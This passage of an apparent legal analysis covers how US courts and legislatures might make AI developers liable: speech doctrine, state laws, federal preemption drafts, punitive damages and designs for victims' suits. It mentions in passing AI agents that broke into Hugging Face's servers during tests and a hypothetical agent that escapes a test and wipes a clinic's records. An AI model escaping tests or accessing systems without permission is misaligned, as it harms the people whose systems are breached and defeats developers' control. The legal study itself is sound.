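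California's state courts may be the first to decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court has grouped twelve suits over ChatGPT. The motion that led to the order discussed eight of them, five of which involve deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Suzanne Adams's son pursue its own case against OpenAI alongside hers. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that he was deciding whether to wait for the state courts and did not decide whether ChatGPT's answers were speech.

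### The murder manual

Even if chatbot output is speech, some of it will fall outside the First Amendment's protection. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists defamation, true threats and incitement among the exceptions. Incitement is hard to prove because, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Chatbot output that helps a man plan an attack for next month would probably not meet that test.

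The best precedent for victims who sue is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a case against the publisher of a manual for contract killers (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, one of them a quadriplegic child. The man who hired him was the ex-husband of one victim and the father of another. Perry had prepared with Paladin's 130-page book *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, and a trial judge dismissed the case because the book did not incite imminent violence.

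The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). According to the Free Speech Center's *Hit Man Manual*, the court held that *Brandenburg* protects the abstract teaching that violence is justified, but not detailed preparation for committing it. The relatives could therefore sue the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

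A chatbot can closely resemble the manual, and may be worse because it can answer follow-up questions about a particular victim. But Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended the book to help criminals commit murder for hire. No AI developer will agree to that, and the Fourth Circuit suggested that the First Amendment might not allow liability for instructions merely because their misuse was foreseeable. A negligence claim over a chatbot's text is therefore much weaker than the claim in *Rice*.

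A weaker suit can still succeed. In the radio contest case, the California Supreme Court rejected the station's free-speech defence even though the station had not meant anyone to drive recklessly. The court wrote that the First Amendment "does not sanction the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word." But the station was running a contest, and a judge might see ChatGPT's answers as closer to a book.

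| What the AI system does | Closest rule | What the victim might have to prove about the speech or act |
|--|--|--|
| Argues that violence is justified | *Brandenburg* | The text was directed to imminent violence and likely to cause it |
| Gives detailed help with a planned killing | *Rice* | The developer intended to help, or possibly was reckless |
| Breaks into a computer | Ordinary laws on conduct | Only what those laws already require |

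Congress could make Clause C more likely to survive a constitutional challenge by limiting it to detailed help for a user who has revealed a violent plan, and by requiring proof that the developer knew of this danger in its system and recklessly ignored it. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to punish true threats, which gives some support for using that standard here. Victims would have to obtain the company's internal safety records, and they would lose if its staff had merely been careless.

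### When an agent acts

Free speech protections are much less of an obstacle to suits over an AI agent's actions. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers used computer code, but the harm did not come from anyone being persuaded by a message, and shutting the agents out did not deprive any listener of an idea. A law against unauthorised access applies in the same way whatever an intruder thinks or writes, and the Supreme Court has long allowed such general laws to apply to people who are also speaking.

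Courts have started to treat an AI agent's access to a computer as a person's act. Techdirt reported in August 2026 on a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person rather than the AI tool accesses the computer. Identifying that person is difficult. The ruling may hurt a victim who cannot identify anyone with the required intent, but it gives a developer little room to argue that the intrusion was speech.

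Some cases will mix speech and conduct. An agent that makes a false police report causes harm through words, but governments have always been able to punish false reports. The Adams case involves only speech, because everything ChatGPT allegedly did to her was in its conversations with her son.

Congress could avoid most of the speech problem by covering only what AI systems do, such as entering computers, moving money or controlling machines. Hugging Face could still sue under such a law, but Suzanne Adams's estate could not, nor could the families of people killed in attacks that a chatbot helped to plan. It would be better to cover text as well, in a separate section that a court could strike down without voiding the rest of the law.

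### Fair notice and old injuries

Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Judges tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and courts have held businesses to a duty of "reasonable care" for centuries. Congress could safely apply that duty to AI developers. A law that made them liable for any "misaligned" model would be easier to challenge as vague unless it defined the word, because researchers disagree about what "misaligned" covers.

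A detailed list of required precautions would give developers the clearest notice, but it would quickly become outdated, and a company that followed it might then escape liability for an obvious danger. A duty of reasonable care avoids that problem, but victims then have to pay experts to argue about what was reasonable.

Retroactivity is a larger problem for people who have already been hurt, because courts presume that a new liability covers only later conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The leading case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf, who was repeatedly harassed by a co-worker at a Texas factory, lost at trial in 1991, when federal law did not allow damages for her kind of claim. Congress added them that November, while her appeal was pending, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the change to her case.

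Congress can choose to make a law retroactive, within limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law existed. But in 1998 the Court struck down a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after the company had stopped mining coal. In *Landgraf*, the Court warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise "a serious constitutional question."

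Congress would be safest covering only conduct after the law takes effect, which would leave the July intrusion at Hugging Face and the killing of Suzanne Adams to existing law. It could instead allow suits over earlier conduct for compensation alone. That would be riskier, but it would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge for recent injuries.

If a company keeps running an older model after the law takes effect, making it pay for later injuries is hardly retroactive, since it could have fixed the model or switched it off. But a developer that published a model's weights years earlier cannot recall the copies. Congress could exempt weights published before the law, but anyone hurt by one of those copies would then have to look for a deployer to sue.

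### How much a jury can add as punishment

Juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but since 1996 the Supreme Court has used due process to limit them. Judges look at how bad the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. When the compensation is large, the limit may be as low as an amount equal to it.

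In *TransUnion*, for example, the jury awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. That is under 10 to 1, but the statutory damages already came to about $8 million across the class, and the Ninth Circuit thought due process allowed at most 4 to 1. It cut the punitive award to $3,936.88 each, which reduced the total award from about $60 million to about $40 million. At the reduced amount per person, the total for the 1,853 people who had standing on the main claim would have been only about $9.1 million.

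If Hugging Face proved $500,000 in losses and persuaded a jury that OpenAI had behaved very badly, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $4.5 million in punitive damages. The total of $5 million would be less than a thousandth of one percent of OpenAI's value, which Florida's complaint puts at $850 billion. The Court has left room for higher ratios when terrible conduct causes a small financial loss, so a jury could perhaps award more, but Hugging Face could not count on keeping the extra money.

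The jury also could not punish OpenAI for hurting anyone else. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow's lawyer had asked jurors to think about other smokers in Oregon, and they awarded her $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that due process forbids punishing a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case, though a jury may consider those injuries in deciding how bad the conduct was. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that "this nuance eludes me," and it is hard to imagine jurors applying the distinction.

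*Philip Morris* is a serious obstacle to using punitive damages against catastrophic risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the developer should pay punitive damages for the disaster it risked. Courts can consider harm that might have happened, but the Court in *Philip Morris* said that this means potential harm to the plaintiff. Most of the people at risk in a near miss would not be parties to the case. If they tried to join as plaintiffs, most would lack standing to claim damages under *TransUnion*.

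Congress could instead set fixed damages in the statute, which courts review more leniently. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for each passenger whom an Arkansas railroad had overcharged by 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1. The Constitution can still limit the total when there are many victims. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ordered a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for 1.85 million illegal phone calls at $500 each. Fixed damages can also be too low for people with serious injuries, unless the law lets victims choose to recover their actual losses, as the intimate-images law does.

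A civil penalty paid to the government could reflect the danger to everyone, because *Philip Morris* concerned punitive damages in a private suit. The people who were hurt would receive none of the penalty unless Congress gave them a share.

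## Could the states create the right instead?

In *Morrison*, Chief Justice Rehnquist treated redress for violence as mainly a matter for the states. A state legislature needs no commerce power or jurisdictional element to create a right to sue. It could even pass Clause B, which covers violence by anyone using an AI system, much as New York City, California and Illinois made attackers liable for gender-motivated violence. *Morrison* would not bar such a law, though the First Amendment and due process would still apply.

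As of early December 2026, no state seems to have passed a general law that lets people sue the developer of an AI system that injured them. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system, but it did not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

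### What the states have passed

California has come closest with AB 316, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on in its suit over the Hugging Face intrusion. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars the defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The state Assembly gave it final approval by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

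AB 316 creates no new claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The statute, published on Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could not tell a jury that its agents, rather than the company, broke into Hugging Face, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to. The two arguments overlap because the more independently a system behaves, the harder its behaviour is to foresee. AB 316 will therefore help most when the developer had some warning, such as an earlier escape.

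California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, does create a private right of action. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for handling talk of suicide and self-harm, and they have extra duties to children. A person who suffers "an injury in fact" because an operator broke these rules can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

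The plaintiff does not have to be the user, so a bereaved parent could probably sue. But the duties concern what happens to the user. A stranger whom the user attacked would have to show that the attack resulted from a missing disclosure or suicide protocol, which will rarely be possible.

The state laws on the most advanced models give injured people even less. SB 53, California's law on reporting serious incidents, also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and also leaves enforcement to officials, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a similar bill in 2026. It is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking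 the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Victims may still benefit from these laws indirectly, because a developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it has given a plaintiff good evidence of carelessness. But only the attorney general can collect the penalty for a violation, and the victim receives none of it.

### When one state's law costs people in another

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, but courts also read it as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is mainly meant to stop states from favouring their own businesses over competitors elsewhere. An AI developer sued under a new state law could argue that the law in effect regulates how it builds models for the whole country.

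Pig farmers made much the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians eat a great deal of pork but produce almost none, so farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost of new barns. The farmers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders, though they did not claim that this law favoured Californian producers.

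All nine justices rejected a rule that broad. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including tort law, affect conduct elsewhere. A carmaker in Michigan, for instance, may redesign a brake because of a verdict in Texas.

The farmers' second argument relied on an older test, which asks whether a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The four dissenters would have let the claim proceed. Six justices kept some version of the test, so a developer could still use it.

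A Commerce Clause challenge to such a state law would probably lose. An injury law compensates people hurt within the state, a benefit that judges have weighed against business costs for centuries. California would also place much of the burden on its own companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. A state with no AI developers would impose the cost entirely on outsiders, but that alone does not make a law invalid. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, although Maryland had no refiners.

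A state has limited power to regulate conduct outside its borders. The Court left in place older decisions against state laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state, and a state cannot use punitive damages to punish conduct that was lawful where it happened and had no connection to the state. A careful legislature would limit the right to suits by people injured in the state and suits against developers based there.

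California could do a lot for victims elsewhere on those terms. Suzanne Adams lived in Connecticut and the Tumbler Ridge victims were in Canada, but both sets of plaintiffs sued in San Francisco because OpenAI is there. The risk is that a strict California law would give developers a reason to leave.

### How a federal law displaces a state one

Congress is a greater threat to state laws than the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all. For an injured person, the important question is whether the federal law displaces only state statutes and regulations or also the common law, the judge-made rules behind most injury suits.

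Two Supreme Court cases show how much a federal law's wording affects whether it blocks state lawsuits. In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker, Mercury Marine, for selling it without a propeller guard. A federal boating law forbade states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" their own "law or regulation" on boat safety, but preserved liability at common law. In 2002 the Court unanimously let the suit go ahead, reading "law or regulation" to mean rules that legislatures and agencies adopt, not a jury's verdict in a negligence case.

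Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she argued that it should have had an airbag. The federal car safety law also preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court held in 2000, by five votes to four, that her suit conflicted with a federal regulation that deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. So a clause that preserves injury suits does not protect all of them.

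### The proposals since December 2025

Efforts to preempt state AI laws began well before the latest bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. By November, Republicans were circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In opposition, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress.

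On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That ground is not strong after the pork case. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. Mitchell (2026) noted in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that it also directed officials to recommend a federal law to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The president cannot displace state law by executive order, so injury suits continue as before.

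In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The White House also recommended barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress applied that bar to civil damages, it would rule out a state version of Clause C, which makes developers pay for crimes their users commit.

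The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill more favorable to plaintiffs. Under its general savings clause, the draft would not preempt "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Some parts would override state laws that conflict with them, while others would let states give more protection. People could still bring ordinary injury suits, but a federal right would mostly replace state claims over digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

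The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing rules "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban applies to any "law or regulation," a phrase that the Supreme Court read in the boating case as not covering negligence suits. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also would not "abridge or alter" common-law remedies, and would spare general laws and rules on how companies deploy AI. A developer might still argue, as in Geier, that a jury should not second-guess testing that a federally licensed auditor had approved, but the argument would probably fail because the draft's wording is so explicit.

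The draft is more likely to block a new state statute than an old common-law claim. DLA Piper notes that the draft defines development as whatever a developer does or directs before deployment, which would probably include the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft would therefore probably block a California law making developers liable for harm from unsafe tests, at least for three years, but it would not block a California Supreme Court ruling that reached the same result by extending negligence law. That would leave plaintiffs one route, though it is odd to let judges experiment but not legislatures.

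SB 243 would survive because it governs chatbots that people already use. AB 316 probably would too, because it governs defences in court rather than how models are built. The laws on advanced models would fare worse. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce a national version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

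Under the draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed auditors, and injury suits against those auditors would almost disappear. The draft makes them immune under both federal and state law when a catastrophic risk they assessed comes about. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The draft counts property damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe. If a model's cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could sue the developer but not an auditor who had knowingly approved a dangerous system.

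Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It keeps the auditors' immunity but preempts less state law. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but could still protect consumers and children. A state law that only compensated injured people would have a good chance of surviving, because it would not create any of those duties. The bill was still in committee when Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

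In September, Reuters reported on a separate Senate negotiation between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design against catastrophic risks, the government could block unsafe releases, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would still allow injury suits. If the final bill did not mention the common law, developers would have a much better chance of succeeding with Honda's argument.

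| Proposal | State law it would displace | Would ordinary injury suits survive? |
|--|--|--|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | Yes |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with some of its parts; most digital-replica claims | Yes, apart from those claims |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Yes against developers; almost never against licensed auditors |
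| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | New duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | The same |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unknown |

### One rule or fifty

Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI's risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." A victim in a state with a short filing deadline or a narrow law of negligence would have less protection than victims elsewhere. Developers also have reason to want one rule, because they generally sell the same model everywhere. If Illinois and New York required different audits, a company would have to satisfy both, and the strictest state could set policy for people who had no vote there.

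Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has done very little so far. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. A state's mistake is also easier to correct than a national one, and other states can see how a law works before they copy it.

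The case for uniform national rules is much stronger for audits and disclosures than for injury suits. A developer can't easily follow two contradictory testing rules, but it can pay damages under one standard in Ohio and another in Oregon, as makers of cars and drugs have long done. Some supporters of preemption accept this distinction. Ball's (2025) model bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combined a three-year national "learning period" with measures to reinforce the common law. Congress could set one national rule for testing and reporting and still let states decide when an injured person can recover damages. If it also created a federal right to sue, it could let states offer broader rights but not narrower ones.

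### The next Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Trahan plans her own bill to confirm that a company can be liable for what its AI system does, her deputy chief of staff said. Her bill could create a private right of action, or it could let only officials enforce it.

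Democrats disagree about preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed Trahan's June draft within hours of its release. Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, can veto any bill they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress must pass every year. Trump might require preemption in return for his signature, because his administration has sought it since 2025. Without such a deal, a new right to sue is more likely to come from a state than from Congress before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

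## Should a victim's suit depend on what the government does?

Whether Congress or a state creates the right to sue, it has to decide what happens to a victim's suit when officials act on the same incident. The victim might have to wait for them, give way to them, or share the case with them. Existing American laws offer four models.

### The four designs

An **independent suit** is the simplest option. The victim can sue any time before the filing deadline, without notifying any agency. If prosecutors charge the defendant, both cases go ahead unless a judge pauses hers. The 1994 remedy worked this way, as do ordinary tort claims and the civil remedy in the federal hacking law.

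An **agency-first suit** requires the victim to complain to officials and wait before suing. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination, a worker must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. She has 180 days to file, or 300 in states with their own anti-discrimination agency. The commission investigates and, if it finds reasonable cause, tries to negotiate a settlement. It can also sue a private employer. If it dismisses the charge, or 180 days pass without a lawsuit or settlement, the worker can get a notice of her right to sue. She then has 90 days to go to court. The commission can delay her suit, but the Supreme Court held in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) that a worker can sue even if the commission has not found reasonable cause.

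A **notice-and-bar suit** gives the government the first chance to act. Under the Clean Water Act, a person affected by pollution must notify the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency, then wait 60 days before suing. She cannot bring her own suit if the state or the agency has gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the polluter, though she can join the government's case if it is in federal court. If she sues, she can win a court order and her legal costs, but any penalties go to the US Treasury.

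This bar gives a defendant a reason to seek a friendly government lawsuit. In 1992 the campaign group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, a company discharging mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. The company's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let Friends of the Earth proceed. An AI developer facing large claims would have the same incentive as Laidlaw.

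In a **suit for the government**, a private person enforces the government's claim and keeps part of the money. The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets people do this over fraud against the United States. Lawyers call the person a relator and the case a *qui tam* suit. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The relator files a complaint under seal, so the defendant does not see it, and gives the government her evidence.
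2. The government has 60 days to decide whether to take over, and a judge can extend that period.
3. If the government takes over, it runs the case and the relator normally gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, she can run the case herself and get 25% to 30%.
4. A government that declined can still step in later for good cause. Once in, it can settle or dismiss the case over her objection, after a hearing.

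California's Private Attorneys General Act works similarly for breaches of labour law. An employee notifies the employer and the state's labour agency, and can generally sue if the agency has not responded within 65 days. Employees now share 35% of the penalties and the state keeps the rest.

### One break-in under each design

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer's AI agent escapes from a test and wipes a small medical clinic's records, which cost $400,000 to restore. By 1 April the clinic knows which company was responsible and has a lawyer. Federal prosecutors open an investigation the same day, and on 1 March 2029 they decline to bring charges. Suppose also that Congress had already passed a right to sue, copied from one of the four models.

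| Design | What the clinic does on 1 April 2027 | When it can take the developer to court | Who gets the money |
|--|--|--|--|
| Independent | Sues | At once | The clinic |
| Agency-first | Files a charge with an agency | From 28 September 2027, if the agency has not acted; until 27 December, if notice of the right to sue arrives on 28 September | The clinic |
| Notice-and-bar | Sends notice | From 31 May 2027, unless the government has already sued or brought charges | The US Treasury |
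| For the government | Files under seal | After the government decides, by 31 May 2027 or later with extensions | Mostly the government; a share for the clinic |

The Clean Water Act bars a citizen's suit only if the government has brought a case in court, so under its rule the investigation alone would not have stopped the clinic from suing. If prosecutors had charged the developer on 20 May 2027, the clinic could not have sued while they pursued the case diligently. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow suits over violations that are wholly in the past, so Congress would have to change the wording for AI to cover an intrusion that ended in a day.

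A share of a penalty is a poor substitute for compensation. If a court ordered the developer to pay the government $1 million, the clinic would get $250,000 to $300,000 if the government had declined the case and $150,000 to $250,000 if it had taken over. Even after winning, the clinic would receive at least $100,000 less than it lost. An insider who knew about the break-in but had lost nothing could collect the same share, so this design rewards informants better than it compensates victims.

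An agency would be more useful to the clinic if it could demand the developer's test records and share them with it. The clinic should be able to ask for that help, but it should not have to wait for it before suing.

### Does the government decline only weak cases?

The False Claims Act offers unusually good evidence on this question because the government publishes how much relators recover after it declines to intervene. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* divide settlements and judgments in *qui tam* cases as follows.

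| Fiscal year | Cases the government joined or otherwise pursued | Cases it declined | Declined cases' share of the total |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2022 | $807 million | $1,199 million | 60% |
| 2023 | $2,029 million | $500 million | 20% |
| 2024 | $2,318 million | $312 million | 12% |
| 2025 | $3,052 million | $2,288 million | 43% |
| October 1986 to September 2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion | 13% |

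Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The amount from cases the government declined to join was also a record, but most of it came from two verdicts, one for $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and one for $289 million against a CVS company. Without them, the amount would have been under $400 million, not far above the previous year's.

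Much of the money may never be collected. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion of the 2025 total came from three verdicts that were on appeal. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) adds that the government had not yet recovered any funds from judgments such as Janssen's.

The whistleblowers' payments also suggest that much less was collected than reported. In declined cases they received $44 million in 2025, less than 2% of the amount reported, although the law gives them at least 25%. The Justice Department calculates their shares from the money actually collected. If they received 25% to 30%, collections were roughly $150 million to $180 million, though a payment and the judgment behind it can fall in different years.

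The figures do show that some declined cases are strong. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* reports that Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio sued Janssen in 2012 and convinced a jury without the government running their case. But the figures are dollar totals, not win rates. They could look much the same if relators pursued 500 declined cases, lost 490 and won ten very large ones.

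The gap in outcomes between fraud cases the government joins and those it declines also cannot show how well it spots weak claims. The government presumably picks cases it expects to win, but its lawyers and investigators also make those cases easier to win. Fraud cases are only a rough guide to AI injuries, because in fraud cases the government is the victim and has its own financial reasons to pursue the large ones.

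### The objection to private enforcers

Janssen also challenges the law that let the two women sue. Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," and sets out how officers are appointed. Janssen argues that whistleblowers exercise executive power without a proper appointment or enough supervision, as Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* reports.

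That argument succeeded in Florida in September 2024. Dr Clarissa Zafirov had accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments, and the government had declined to join her suit. Judge Kathryn Mizelle held that the *qui tam* provisions were unconstitutional because a relator is an officer of the United States and had not been properly appointed.

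On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit unanimously set that ruling aside. An officer must hold a "continuing" position, and the court found that a relator does not. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) lists the reasons: her role ends with her case, she is paid once, and only if she succeeds, and a second relator cannot take her place. According to Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026), the judges relied partly on an old Supreme Court case, which held that a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension claimant he examined was not an officer.

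The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected similar challenges, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But the Eleventh Circuit sent two other objections back to Mizelle. One is that the president has too little control over relators to ensure that they execute the law faithfully. The other, described in Goodwin's *Eleventh Circuit’s Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open* (2026), is that only the president may bring enforcement suits on behalf of the United States. She could therefore strike the provisions down again.

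Three Supreme Court justices have said these questions deserve attention, and Morgan Lewis expects the issue to reach the Court soon. The most obvious candidate, Janssen's appeal, has stalled because the Third Circuit referred it to a mediator after hearing it in March 2026. Another challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit.

The government's best answer is that it can stop a relator whenever it has a good reason. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and later sued over trial data she said was fraudulent. The government declined to take over the case but later stepped in to end it, saying her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies. Judge Willett, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* on 13 November 2026, said the claims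 "remain the Government's to control" and upheld the dismissal.

Because the government controls the suit, this design is easier to defend in court but much less attractive to a victim. An administration that wanted to protect an AI company from a relator's suit could end the suit if it gave the judge adequate reasons.

A person suing over her own injury largely avoids the problem because she is not using the president's power. The 1994 remedy made the attacker "liable to the party injured," in the words of the U.S. Code, while a relator sues in the government's name. People were suing over their own injuries before the presidency existed. Jackson's case included both kinds of claim. She also sued her employer for firing her, and the government's decision to end the fraud claims did not end that one. The judges considered it separately and rejected it because she had not alleged enough facts.

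The less a suit concerns the plaintiff's own loss, the weaker this protection is. In *TransUnion*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that letting unharmed people sue would infringe the executive branch's Article II authority as well as violate the standing rules. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Justice Kennedy raised the question whether private litigants may seek fines payable to the government, but the Court did not decide it. A right to sue AI developers for compensation should survive even if the False Claims Act is struck down, but a federal bounty for exposing unsafe AI tests might not. A state could offer the bounty with less legal risk, because Article II does not bind the states.

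### When a prosecution is under way

The best reason for making victims wait is that a civil suit can interfere with a prosecution. Both sides in a civil case can question witnesses under oath before trial, which criminal defendants usually cannot do, so a developer under investigation could use the clinic's suit to learn what the prosecution's witnesses would say. The suit could also create a problem for the developer's engineers. They could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a civil jury may hold that silence against them, and the company itself has no right to stay silent.

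Judges can pause all or part of a civil case to deal with these problems, and some statutes specify when they must. The trafficking victims' law, for example, requires a pause during an investigation as well as a prosecution. That rule would have paused the clinic's suit from April 2027 until March 2029, even though no charges followed.

The False Claims Act has a better rule. A judge can halt particular requests for evidence for up to 60 days if the government shows that they would interfere with its investigation or prosecution. To get more time, the government must show that it has been working with reasonable diligence and that the requests would still interfere. Under this rule, the rest of the clinic's suit could have continued, and prosecutors would have had to justify the halt about a dozen times if each extension also lasted 60 days. An AI law should also have the judge order the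 developer to preserve the model and its logs during any pause, since the developer may otherwise retire the system before the clinic's experts can examine it.

Waiting can also help a victim, because a conviction is powerful evidence. The U.S. Code (2010) provides that a defendant convicted of fraud cannot deny the essential elements of the offence in a False Claims Act case about the same transaction. The rule applies even after a plea of no contest, which plaintiffs in other civil cases usually cannot use. A similar federal rule covers victims' suits after a conviction that leads to a restitution order. If a jury convicted the developer of hacking, the clinic would not have to prove that somebody at the company intended the access, and could concentrate on proving its losses.

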